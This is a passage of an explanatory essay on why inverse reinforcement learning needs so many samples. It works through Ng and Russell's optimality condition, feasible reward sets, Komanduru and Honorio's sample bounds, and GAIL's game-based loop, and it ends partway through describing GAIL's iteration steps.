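# Why inverse reinforcement learning needs so many samples

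## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what counts as a sample

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function under which an expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. The expert is usually a human or a well-trained program, and the reward function gives each situation or action a numerical score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

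Such methods can need very little data from the expert but a great deal of practice. GAIL, a close relative of IRL, trains a program to fool a classifier that tells its behaviour from the expert's. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), GAIL needs as few as 200 recorded expert steps on most tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, but up to 25 million steps of its own. Everything the learner finds out about the expert comes from the 200 steps, so the 25 million must serve another purpose, which researchers explain in different ways. Their explanations rely on a few definitions and one inequality from 2000.

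### The decision problem

IRL papers nearly always model the expert's situation as a Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these parts:

- a set of S states and a set of A actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ (many papers call these the dynamics);
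- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward t steps in the future by γ^t.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward about 69 steps ahead has half the weight of an immediate one. Other papers drop the discount and stop the process after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow a discount, a fixed horizon, or both.

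A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Its value function gives the total discounted reward to expect from a starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The Q function answers a slightly different question, namely how much to expect after taking some particular action a first and following π from then on:

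Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V^π(s′) over the next states s′ that a may lead to).

A policy is optimal if it achieves the highest possible value from every starting state, and at least one such policy exists. An IRL problem keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor or horizon, but replaces the reward with the expert's policy or demonstrations of it.

### Where the problem came from, and why anyone wants a reward

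In 1964, before the problem had its current name, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which quadratic costs would make a fixed linear control law optimal for a given linear system. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought a version of this question to machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. They also derived three algorithms, two for a policy known in full and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded trajectories.

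Behavioural cloning is a simpler alternative that copies the expert's actions by supervised learning and needs neither a reward nor any practice in the environment. The case for recovering a reward instead rests largely on its usefulness when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat Russell's argument that even a small change, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still describes the task and a learner can optimise it again. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a reward is interpretable, since it helps an observer understand why the expert acts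 as it does.

Rewards are also hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a robot that inserts a peg while seeing only camera pixels, a simple task whose reward is awkward to specify. A reward for driving is much harder to write, though most adults can demonstrate driving.

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward. One is to learn the reward itself, as when eliciting a person's preferences. The other is to find a good policy, which is called apprenticeship learning, and here a wrong reward is acceptable if it produces the right behaviour.

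### Ng and Russell's condition

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a column of S numbers, one per state, and the expert's policy is deterministic and fully known. Let P_expert be the S × S matrix whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state when the expert acts in s. Let P_a be the same kind of matrix for taking action a in every state. The derivation takes four steps.

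1. The expert's value is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next: V = R + γP_expert V. Moving terms gives (I − γP_expert)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and so V = (I − γP_expert)⁻¹R. The inverse exists because, as Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it out, it equals the series I + γP_expert + γ²P_expert² + …, which converges when γ is below 1. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s, with later visits discounted.

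2. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action beats the expert's in any state: Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, a) for all s and a. If some action did beat it, switching to that action would be an improvement. Conversely, if none does, then V satisfies Bellman's optimality equation, V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), and that equation has only one solution, the optimal value function.

3. Write out both sides of the inequality: R(s) + γ(P_expert V)(s) ≥ R(s) + γ(P_a V)(s). The R(s) terms cancel, since the reward for being in s is the same whatever the agent does there. Dividing by γ (assumed positive) leaves P_expert V ≥ P_a V, entry by entry. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, takes the same route to this point.

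4. Substitute the formula for V from step 1:

(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The policy is optimal if and only if R satisfies these inequalities. Because they are linear in R, Ng and Russell could search for R with standard linear programming software. Apart from R, the inequalities contain only the discount factor and the transition probabilities, including those for actions the expert never takes.

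### Two states and one preference

For example, suppose there are two states and two actions. From either state, one action always leads to state 1 and the other to state 2. The expert always picks the action that leads to state 2. The rewards of the two states are r1 and r2.

Both rows of P_expert are then (0, 1) and both rows of P_a are (1, 0), so both rows of the difference are (−1, 1). The condition therefore compares the values of the two states, and it reduces to V(2) ≥ V(1). An expert in state 2 stays there for good and collects V(2) = r2/(1 − γ). An expert in state 1 collects r1 once and then moves to state 2 for good, so V(1) = r1 + γr2/(1 − γ). Subtracting gives

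V(2) − V(1) = r2 − r1.

The discount factor drops out, and the condition is r2 ≥ r1. Rewards of (0, 1), (−5, 3) and (0.99, 1) all satisfy it, so even a complete and noiseless record of the expert's policy determines only the order of the two rewards, not how far apart they are. The reward R = 0 also satisfies the condition, with equality, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. So does any constant reward, in this problem and in every other with state-only rewards, because the rows of P_expert and P_a all sum to one and a constant cancels in the difference.

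*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this degeneracy as the central difficulty and uses a heuristic to choose among the rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal. Its linear program caps the size of each reward and maximises the margin between the expert's action and the next best action, minus λ times the total size of the rewards. In the two-state problem, the program maximises 2(r2 − r1) − λ(|r1| + |r2|). The solution sets r2 to the cap and r1 to minus the cap when λ is below 2, and sets both to zero when λ is above 2. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so which reward is inferred depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

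### The feasible reward set

One way to avoid the arbitrary choice is to keep every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. These rewards form the feasible reward set. In the example, this set is the half-plane r2 ≥ r1, or exactly half of the square if the rewards must lie between −1 and 1.

Metelli and colleagues define the set for problems with a fixed horizon H, where rewards may depend on the state, the action and the stage h of the process. They use the advantage of an action, which is its Q value minus the value of following the expert's policy from the same state and stage. A bounded reward is feasible when no action has a positive advantage anywhere. They also restate an earlier result that gives every feasible reward explicitly:

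r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − (average of V_{h+1} over next states) − (a penalty, if the expert never takes a in s at stage h).

Under this recipe, any V that is zero after the last stage, combined with any non-negative penalties for the actions the expert avoids, gives a feasible reward if the result stays within the bounds. This leaves many free numbers, one for each state and stage and another for each avoided action. The formula does not depend on how often a randomising expert takes each action, only on whether the expert ever takes it, because an optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions.

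Estimating the whole set of rewards postpones the choice of a single one until it is needed. It also gives theorists a target that does not depend on a tie-breaking rule, and much of the sample theory for IRL concerns this set.

### Demonstrations, interactions and queries

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. Demonstrations take up the expert's time, and papers count them either in whole trajectories or in single steps. For instance, GAIL's 200 expert steps came from four trajectories.

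An environment interaction is one step that the learner itself takes, in the real world or in a simulator. The learner must continue from the state it ends up in, so to observe what an action does in a distant state, it must first find a way to reach that state. This causes the exploration problem in reinforcement learning.

A simulator query removes that restriction. The learner names any state and action and receives a next state drawn with the correct probabilities. Theory papers call this access to a generative model. Chen and colleagues point out that it removes the need to explore and leaves only the statistical problem. GAIL's 25 million steps took place in simulation software, but they count as environment interactions rather than simulator queries because GAIL plays episodes forward from a start.

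*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which introduced GAIL, already drew this distinction, describing the method as quite efficient in expert data but not particularly efficient in environment interaction. Theoretical papers do not always draw it. In the set-up of Metelli and colleagues, the learner picks a state, an action and a stage, and a single sample returns both a random next state and the action that the expert would take in the chosen state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) likewise discusses algorithms whose sample count is the number of calls to a generative model of both the environment and the expert. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) instead defines sample complexity as a pair of numbers, the number of samples of the expert's policy and the number of episodes that the learner plays in the environment. Each episode is H steps long, so the second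 number must be multiplied by H to compare it with a count of steps.

A learner also gets far more information from an expert it can query about any state than from a few recordings, which cover only the states the expert happened to visit. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* describes being able to query any state as the easiest setting for the learner. A theorem that assumes this access may be little help in estimating how many recordings a real project needs.

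### Accuracy, confidence and sample complexity

Samples are random, so no finite number of them guarantees an exact answer. Theorists therefore choose an acceptable error ε and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of samples it needs to get within ε of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity of a problem is the smallest number of samples with which any algorithm can do this.

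Estimating a single unknown probability shows how the tolerances affect the number of samples needed. Suppose an action leads to state 2 with some unknown probability, and the learner estimates it by trying the action m times and counting. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738 tries. Halving the error to 0.025 raises it to 2,952. Keeping the error at 0.05 and cutting the failure probability tenfold, to 0.005, raises it only to 1,199. The number of tries grows with 1/ε² but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, and the same pattern appears in most of the bounds for IRL.

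Papers that use the term "sample complexity" differ in what ε measures. Metelli and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of rewards, the true feasible set and the estimated one. Their estimate is good when every reward in each set has a close neighbour in the other. Komanduru and Honorio seek a single reward and require only that the expert's policy be optimal for it under the true transition probabilities.

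Arora and Doshi review ways to judge a single recovered reward. Comparing it directly with the true reward is a poor test, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Counting the states in which the learned policy agrees with the expert's is not much better, since one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They settle on the loss in value, which is how much worse the learned policy does than the expert's under the true reward. Computing this loss requires knowing the true reward, so it can be used to test a method but not to check its results in practice. A bound for one of these criteria does not apply to another without further argument, even when the two formulas look alike.

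### The usual loop

Ng and Russell's condition assumes a fully known policy and a list of states short enough to put in a matrix. With only recordings to go on, or with too many states to list, most methods search for a reward by trial and correction:

1. Guess a reward.
2. Solve for a policy that does well under it.
3. Compare that policy's behaviour with the expert's.
4. Revise the reward and go back to step 2.

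Ng and Russell's third algorithm already works this way. In The Gradient's account, it keeps a list of candidate policies, uses a linear program to pick the reward that makes the expert look best against all of them, finds the optimal policy for that reward by standard reinforcement learning, and adds that policy to the list. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer explain, models an expert who values some randomness as well as reward, and it changes the reward in smaller steps. At each step it solves for the policy in full, then adjusts the reward weights once, raising the weight of whatever the expert encounters more often than the learner does.

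For example, in the two-state problem with no randomness and γ = 0.9, the learner starts in state 1 and guesses the reward (1, 0). The best policy under that guess stays in state 1 forever, making 10 discounted visits to state 1 and none to state 2. The expert makes 1 discounted visit to state 1 and 9 to state 2. Adding a tenth of the difference, (−9, 9), changes the reward to (0.1, 0.9). The best policy under the new reward moves to state 2 and stays there. Its visits match the expert's, so the loop stops after two rounds.

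None of this required samples from the environment, because the transition probabilities were known. Classical IRL also assumes they are known. Ramachandran and Amir, for example, define the problem as learning the reward given the dynamics. Step 2 then needs only computation. Value iteration, a standard method for it, repeatedly recalculates every Q value from the current estimates, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. By Chen and colleagues' formula, reducing an error from 10 to 0.01 at γ = 0.9 takes about 70 sweeps, regardless of the number of states. A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to act in the environment to find a good policy in step 2, and usually also to see how that policy behaves in step 3.

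## The case that unknown transition probabilities are the main cost

The simplest explanation for the sample counts is that the learner needs them to learn what its actions do. Komanduru and Honorio developed this explanation in papers from 2019 and 2021. A real learner has to estimate both the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts how Metelli and colleagues in 2021 split the error in a recovered reward into a part from each. Komanduru and Honorio remove the second part by giving the learner the expert's whole policy. Every sample in their formulas therefore goes to estimating the transition probabilities, and a learner that already knew those would need no samples.

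### A preference hidden in noise

In the two-state problem above, each action led to one state with certainty, so one trial of each action would have shown the learner all the transitions. Suppose instead that the two actions have almost the same effect. From either state, the expert's action leads to state 2 with probability 0.501, and the other action leads there with probability 0.500. Otherwise the next state is state 1. The learner knows that the current state doesn't affect these probabilities, but doesn't know their values.

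The rows of P_expert are now (0.499, 0.501) and the rows of P_a are (0.500, 0.500), so they differ by (−0.001, 0.001). Since the current state has no effect on the next one, V(2) − V(1) is again r2 − r1, and Ng and Russell's condition becomes

(0.501 − 0.500)(r2 − r1) ≥ 0.

The answer is r2 ≥ r1, as before, but to reach it the learner has to know which of the two actions makes state 2 more likely. If it gets the order wrong, the first bracket changes sign and the learner concludes that the expert prefers state 1.

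With m trials of each action, the two observed frequencies differ by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5/m). After 20,000 trials of each, the standard deviation is 0.005, five times the average difference, and the learner gets the order wrong 42% of the time. After two million trials of each, the standard deviation falls to 0.0005 and the learner is wrong about 2% of the time.

The separability margin, β, measures how hard a problem is in this respect. The left-hand side of each of Ng and Russell's inequalities is the advantage of the expert's action divided by γ. Each reward whose absolute values add up to 1 has a smallest left-hand side, and β is the largest of these minimums. Here (0, 1) and every other such reward with r1 ≤ 0 ≤ r2 reach that maximum, and β = 0.001. The number of trials needed grows as 1/β². If the expert's action reached state 2 with probability 0.510,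 β would be ten times larger, at 0.01, and 20,000 trials of each action would be enough instead of two million.

### Three regimes

With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each state i and each action a that the expert avoids there. Komanduru and Honorio collect the coefficients of each inequality into a row of n numbers,

F(a, i) = (P_expert(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_expert)⁻¹,

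where P(i) is row i of the matrix. The inequality is then F(a, i)·R ≥ 0. Each F can be drawn as an arrow from the origin in n-dimensional space, and a reward R passes if its own arrow makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with every one of them. Whether such a reward exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the arrowheads, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

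- If the origin is inside the hull, the arrows point every way and no useful reward fits. An example is an expert who, in each of two states, picks the action more likely to lead to the other state. The choice in state 1 favours state 2 and the choice in state 2 favours state 1, so only equal rewards explain both.
- If the origin is on the boundary of the hull, some useful rewards fit, but under each of them at least one other action ties with the expert's.
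- If the origin is outside the hull, infinitely many rewards fit, and some of them make the expert's action strictly better than every other in every state.

Komanduru and Honorio say the first regime has no non-zero solution. This holds only for rewards that differ between states, because a constant reward is always a solution.

In the boundary regime, no finite number of samples is enough. Suppose the expert's choice in one state implies that state 1 is worth at least as much as state 2, while its choice in another state implies the reverse. Then the two values must be equal, and the arrows for these two constraints point in exactly opposite directions. Arrows built from estimated probabilities will not be quite opposite, and more trials reduce this error without ever removing it. Depending on the direction of the error, the estimated problem has either no useful solution or many solutions,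 almost none of which keep the two values equal as the true problem requires.

For this reason the theorems cover only the third regime, where β is positive. A NeurIPS reviewer of Komanduru and Honorio's 2019 paper asked how much this excludes. It excludes some ordinary problems, such as a robot on a grid whose goal is in a corner. At the goal, moving left and moving down both run into a wall and leave the robot in place. The two actions have identical effects there, so no reward can favour one over the other, and β is zero. A person would merge the two actions, but a learner that sees only noisy frequencies can't be sure they are the same.

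### From estimated probabilities to a reward

In place of Ng and Russell's linear program, the 2019 paper uses a support vector machine, a standard method for separating points with a plane. As Komanduru and Honorio write it, the learner looks for the reward with the smallest total size

|R(1)| + |R(2)| + … + |R(n)|

subject to F̂(a, i)·R ≥ 1 for every state and every action the expert avoids there. The hat marks a quantity computed from estimated probabilities. The 1 on the right is only a matter of scale, since any reward that makes the expert strictly better everywhere can be multiplied up until it passes, but it rules out R = 0. With exact probabilities the smallest solution has total size 1/β. In the noisy two-state problem that is 1,000, so a near tie shows up as a very large reward.

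The proof that this works is short. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within ε of the true F, where ε < β.

1. Replacing F̂ by F changes F·R by at most ε times the total size of R. The recovered reward R̂ therefore satisfies F·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε × (size of R̂).
2. The best reward of size 1 has F·R ≥ β, and so F̂·R ≥ β − ε. Dividing it by β − ε gives a reward that meets the constraints. R̂ is the smallest reward that does so, and its size is therefore at most 1/(β − ε).
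3. Together these give F·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is zero or more whenever ε ≤ β/2.

So the learner has to estimate F to within half the margin. The margin is usually unknown, but the first step provides a way to check the result afterwards. The learner can compute ε from the number of samples and multiply it by the size of the recovered reward. If the product is well below 1, the reward is very probably correct.

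### How the errors grow

The learner observes only single transitions and has to build F from them. The inverse in the formula adds up predictions for one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on without end, so small errors in the single-step probabilities accumulate.

If every transition probability is off by at most η, Komanduru and Honorio show that the estimated chance of being in a given state after j steps is off by at most ((j − 1)n + 1)η. Each extra step adds up to nη, because the error can enter through any of the n states the process might be passing through. With 7 states, an error of 0.001 in single steps could become 0.064 after ten steps. Weighting each step by its discount and adding them all up gives

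error in F ≤ 2η · ((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)².

For 7 states, this is about 4η when γ = 0.1 and about 139,000η when γ = 0.99. The number of samples grows with the square of this factor, so in theory the discount factor can matter far more than the number of states.

### The theorem, and what it counts

The rest is the familiar statistics of estimating a probability by counting. Theorem 5.2 states that the recovered reward makes the expert's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

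m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ).

Here m is the number of samples, n the number of states, k the number of actions, γ the discount factor, β the separability margin, δ the acceptable chance of failure, and α a lower limit on the chance of reaching any given state in one step from the starting state. The logarithm is natural.

In the proof, one sample is a two-step trial. The learner begins in the starting state, takes the expert's action once, lands in some state j, then takes the action it is studying and records where that leads. The number of trials for each action is m. Only about a fraction α of them start their second step in the hardest state to reach, which is why α appears in the denominator. The chances of landing in the n states add up to 1, so α can't exceed 1/n.

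Komanduru and Honorio test problems with 7 states, 7 actions, γ = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.0032. With δ = 0.05, the parts of the formula are

- 64/β² = 6.25 million;
- the squared growth factor, (1.6/0.81)² ≈ 3.9;
- log(196/0.05) ≈ 8.3.

Their product is about 2 × 10⁸, and the theorem requires that number divided by α. Since α is at most 1/7, that is at least 1.4 billion trials of each action, in a problem with 49 state-action pairs. Nearly all of this comes from the small margin β. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.0032, the formula would give about 1.4 million.

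The theorem also doesn't count the steps a learner needs to find its way to distant states. It assumes that the learner can reach every state in one step from the start, which is rarely true outside small random problems. It isn't true on a large grid or in a maze, for example.

This assumption also limits an improvement in the published version of the paper, where Komanduru and Honorio replace n in the growth factor with d, the largest number of next states that any action can lead to from any one state. In a grid world, d might be 5 while n is 10,000. No action can then reach every state in one step, so α is zero. To benefit from a small d, the learner needs some other way into every state, such as random starting points or a simulator that can start in any state. Even with uniformly random starts, each state would come up only once in n trials on average.

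### Tests on small random problems

Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on randomly generated problems: 30 with 5 states and 5 actions, 30 with 7 of each, and 20 with 10 of each. They checked that every problem was separable and set γ to 0.1. They estimated the transition probabilities from trajectories with random starting states and random actions. They then ran the support vector method and Ng and Russell's linear program on the same estimates, and counted a trial as a success if the recovered reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities.

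The support vector method reached nearly 100% success shortly after the theoretically sufficient number of samples, while the linear program's success rate remained much lower. A likely reason is that the linear program maximises the sum of the margins over all states. It can leave one state with no margin in exchange for larger margins elsewhere, and then the slightest error in that state's transition probabilities makes the reward fail.

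In the published version, Komanduru and Honorio compared the new method with three more on the 7-state problems: Bayesian IRL, Gaussian process IRL and the game-based Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. All three also did much worse. The test somewhat favours the new method, because the other methods don't all share its goal or assumptions. Multiplicative weights is designed to find a policy that earns as much as the expert's. Gaussian process IRL uses a different model of the expert, so the policy it recovers may not be exactly optimal even when the learner has the true transition probabilities.

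It is harder to judge how closely the theory predicts the turning point. In describing the results, Komanduru and Honorio give the sufficient number of samples only as an order of magnitude, n²/β² · log(nk). Without constant factors, that is about 19 million for the 7-state problems, or just over 1% of the 1.4 billion from the full formula. Either way, the support vector method needed a very large number of samples for problems with only 7 states.

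Another reviewer of Komanduru and Honorio's paper objected that all the test problems were tiny and asked for grid worlds, Atari games or navigation. The choice of discount factor matters at least as much as their size. At γ = 0.1 the effective horizon is 1.1 steps, so the expert hardly looks beyond the next state and errors hardly grow through the inverse. At γ = 0.99 and the same margin, the formula for 7 states would give 2.5 × 10¹⁷/α. No experiment could collect anywhere near that many samples, and the tests don't show whether a real learner would need so many.

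### A lower bound from information theory

Proving that a problem is hard requires a lower bound on the number of samples, which holds for every possible method. A theorem that some number of samples is sufficient can't show this, because a better method or proof might reduce that number greatly. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves a lower bound that *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) credits as the first for IRL.

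The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess which of N equally likely possibilities is true. If the data carry at most I units of information about the answer, then any method is wrong with probability at least

1 − (I + log 2)/log N.

To apply Fano's inequality, Komanduru and Honorio build a family of problems that look nearly the same but need different rewards. Each has n states and two actions. In every problem, the expert's action leads to each state with probability 1/n. The other action's probabilities are slightly higher for some states and slightly lower for others, and only these deviations differ between problems. To choose them, Komanduru and Honorio place points on a sphere at least a fixed angle apart and join neighbouring points into flat faces. Each face defines one problem, and the direction of its centre defines that problem's reward. Because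 the faces don't overlap, each reward makes the expert's action optimal only in its own problem. A method that finds a correct reward has therefore identified the problem, and Fano's inequality limits how often it can do that.

In the simplest version, the family has n members. For n = 7, log N is 1.95, and reducing the error probability to one half requires at least 0.28 units of information. With β = 0.0032, the problems are so alike that one step of a trajectory carries at most 0.00075 units. Dividing 0.28 by 0.00075 gives about 370 steps, and with fewer steps every method fails at least half the time.

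The general formula behind this figure scales as log n/(n²β²). For a fixed margin β, the bound falls as states are added because of how the family is built, which doesn't mean that large problems are easy. The abstract of *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a different rate, n log n, without mentioning a condition on β. The proof obtains this rate by shrinking the margin in proportion to n^(−3/2). At 1,000 states, the margin is about 0.00002 and the bound is roughly 800 samples, less than one per state.

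Komanduru and Honorio also compared the bound with experiments on the same kind of 7-state problem. All five methods (the support vector method, the linear program and the three added for comparison) succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was below or close to the bound. Their success rates began to improve only well above it. The theorem predicts the low success rates, but they would also occur if the true requirement were a thousand times higher.

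### Between 370 and 1.4 billion

According to theory, then, the number of samples needed for the 7-state problems is between 370 steps and 1.4 billion trials of each action. The units differ slightly, but the second number is millions of times larger than the first.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is much larger than it looks from their headline rates, n log n and n² log(nk), which seem to differ by little more than a factor of n. The first rate holds only when the margin β shrinks with n, while the second treats β as fixed. If we put the shrinking β into the 2019 formula, along with α = 1/n as in the lower bound's family of problems, the upper bound grows as n⁶ times a logarithm.

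Much of the gap between the bounds is probably due to a loose upper bound. In the noisy two-state problem, two million trials of each action in each state, or four million per action, are enough to keep the total risk of error below 5%, even if the learner doesn't know that the current state has no effect on the next one. With γ = 0.9, the upper bound in Theorem 5.2 is 27 trillion. Most of the excess comes from the growth factor, which allows for errors that build up through the matrix inverse. Errors don't build up in this problem because the next state doesn't depend on the current one.

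*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) provides further evidence. It recovers a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed, from constraints at randomly sampled states and actions. In its experiments, the version that had to estimate the transition probabilities needed many more of these samples to reach the same confidence as the version that knew them. The version that estimated them still did much better than the paper's theorem guaranteed. Not knowing the transition probabilities therefore increases the number of samples needed, but worst-case formulas are a poor guide to how much.

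The lower bound doesn't fully explain the sample requirement either. The two-state problem needs on the order of 1/β² trials, because no method can reliably tell 0.501 from 0.500 with much less data. But the 2021 bound is uninformative for two states, since its formula is positive only above four states.

All of these 1/β² counts depend on randomness in the environment. If each action in each state always has the same result, one trial of each combination reveals the transition probabilities exactly, and the 7-state problem needs 49 trials however small its margin. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic once the state and action are fixed, so GAIL's 25 million steps there can't be needed to average away noise in the transitions. Not knowing the transitions may still mean that GAIL needs many samples, because the states are continuous and the learner has to reach the useful ones. But Theorem 5.2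 doesn't measure the samples needed for exploring and generalising.

### Does a near tie matter?

Another, more basic objection is that when β is tiny, the expert's action in some state is barely better than another, so a learner that confuses the two may lose very little reward.

The noisy two-state problem supports this. Let the true reward be (0, 1), with γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1. The expert's policy earns 9 × 0.501 = 4.509. A learner that got the order wrong recovers a reward that wrongly favours state 1, always takes the other action and earns 9 × 0.500 = 4.500. Millions of trials would have corrected the error, but they would have gained the learner only 0.009, or 0.2% of the expert's value.

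Many researchers would count this learner as successful. Bajgar and colleagues, for instance, call an action approximately correct if it loses less than ε(1 − γ) compared with the best one, where ε is the total loss they accept. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.001. The wrong action in the example loses 0.0009 each time, so it counts as approximately correct.

Komanduru and Honorio deliberately set a stricter goal. They want a reward that reproduces the expert's policy, and they argue that one that only leads to similar value can be useless for that. The objection is also limited because β is a minimum over all states and actions. A small β shows that one comparison is close, but not how close the others are, and too few samples could lead to mistakes in those as well.

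A stronger reply is that the reward should still be useful after the environment changes, which was the main argument for recovering it rather than copying the expert. Suppose the learner uses its backwards reward in the original two-state problem, where each action reliably leads to one state. The right behaviour from state 1 is to move to state 2 and stay there, which earns 9 under the true reward. The learner instead stays in state 1 and earns nothing. The mistake therefore loses 9 in this environment, a thousand times the 0.009 it lost in the noisy one.

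*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss that matters in this case. For each environment in a given set, it takes the best policy for the recovered reward and measures how far that policy falls short of the best achievable value, with both judged by the expert's true reward. The loss is the largest shortfall in the set. The paper shows that a reward can be poorly determined in the respects that hardly affect behaviour in the demonstration environment, and that these errors do damage in any environment where behaviour depends on them.

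Villin and colleagues propose choosing the environment in which the expert demonstrates. They assume that changing the environment is easy compared with getting more of the expert's time, as when a robotics lab changes the weight or friction of an object. In their experiments, choosing environments this way produced equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. In the two-state example, it reduces the number of trials. If the expert shows its preference in the reliable environment, one trial of each action in each state is enough to recover r2 ≥ r1, and the learner doesn't have to distinguish 0.501 from 0.500.

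## The case that repeated reinforcement learning is the main cost

Random transitions can't explain why GAIL needs millions of steps in a deterministic simulator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) blame the reinforcement learning inside most IRL methods. They regard imitation as the easier problem, because the demonstrations already show where a good policy goes, while a reinforcement learner has to find that out by exploring. The usual IRL loop therefore turns a fairly easy problem into a series of hard reinforcement learning problems. Villin and colleagues made a related point in 2026, writing that reinforcement learning runs account for most of the computation in any IRL method, though they were not discussing samples.

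The explanation contains two claims: a reinforcement learning run takes many samples, and IRL requires many such runs. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

### A game between a policy and a reward

Swamy and colleagues describe the loop as a game. One player chooses a policy π, and the other chooses a reward function f from a set of candidates. Let J(π, f) be the total reward that π can expect in an episode of H steps if f is the reward. The reward player tries to make the expert look better than the learner, and the policy player tries to close the gap:

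minimise over π the maximum over f of J(expert, f) − J(π, f).

If the policy player reduces the largest gap to ε, the learner performs within ε of the expert under every candidate reward. This includes the true reward if it is one of the candidates, although the learner never identifies it.

In the earlier two-state example, the learner's discounted state visits were (10, 0) and the expert's were (1, 9). With rewards between −1 and 1, the reward player does best by choosing (−1, 1). The expert then scores 8 and the learner −10, a gap of 18. Once the learner's visits match the expert's, the gap is zero for every reward.

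There are two common ways to play this game. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the policy player solves fully for a policy in each round, and the reward player changes the reward slightly. In the other version, the reward player switches outright to the most damaging reward, and the policy player finds a policy that does well against the average of all the rewards so far. In Swamy and colleagues' versions of both algorithms, each round includes a full reinforcement learning run. This run is the inner loop, and revising the reward is the outer loop.

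Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound how far the learner ends up behind the expert. After N rounds, the average policy's shortfall under the true reward is at most

(policy player's total shortfall)/N + H · (reward player's total regret)/N.

The policy player's shortfall is how far it fell behind the expert under the rewards it faced. The reward player's regret is how much larger the gap between learner and expert would have been if it had used the best single reward in every round. If the reward player uses gradient descent, its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) splits the learner's overall shortfall into the same two terms and gives an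 algorithm with a proven limit on how many samples it needs. In that algorithm too, the reward player only takes gradient steps, and the policy player does the exploring.

### Where the interactions go

To compare rewards, the reward player needs the expert's value, J(expert, f), and the learner's value, J(π, f). The expert's value comes from the recordings, so the algorithm uses every interaction with the environment to estimate the learner's value or find a better policy. The number of interactions needed depends on the method.

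In GAIL, one batch of episodes serves both purposes. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Play a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Adjust the classifier slightly, so that it better separates this batch from the expert's recordings.
3. Use the classifier's output as a reward and update the policy once.
4. Discard the batch and start again.

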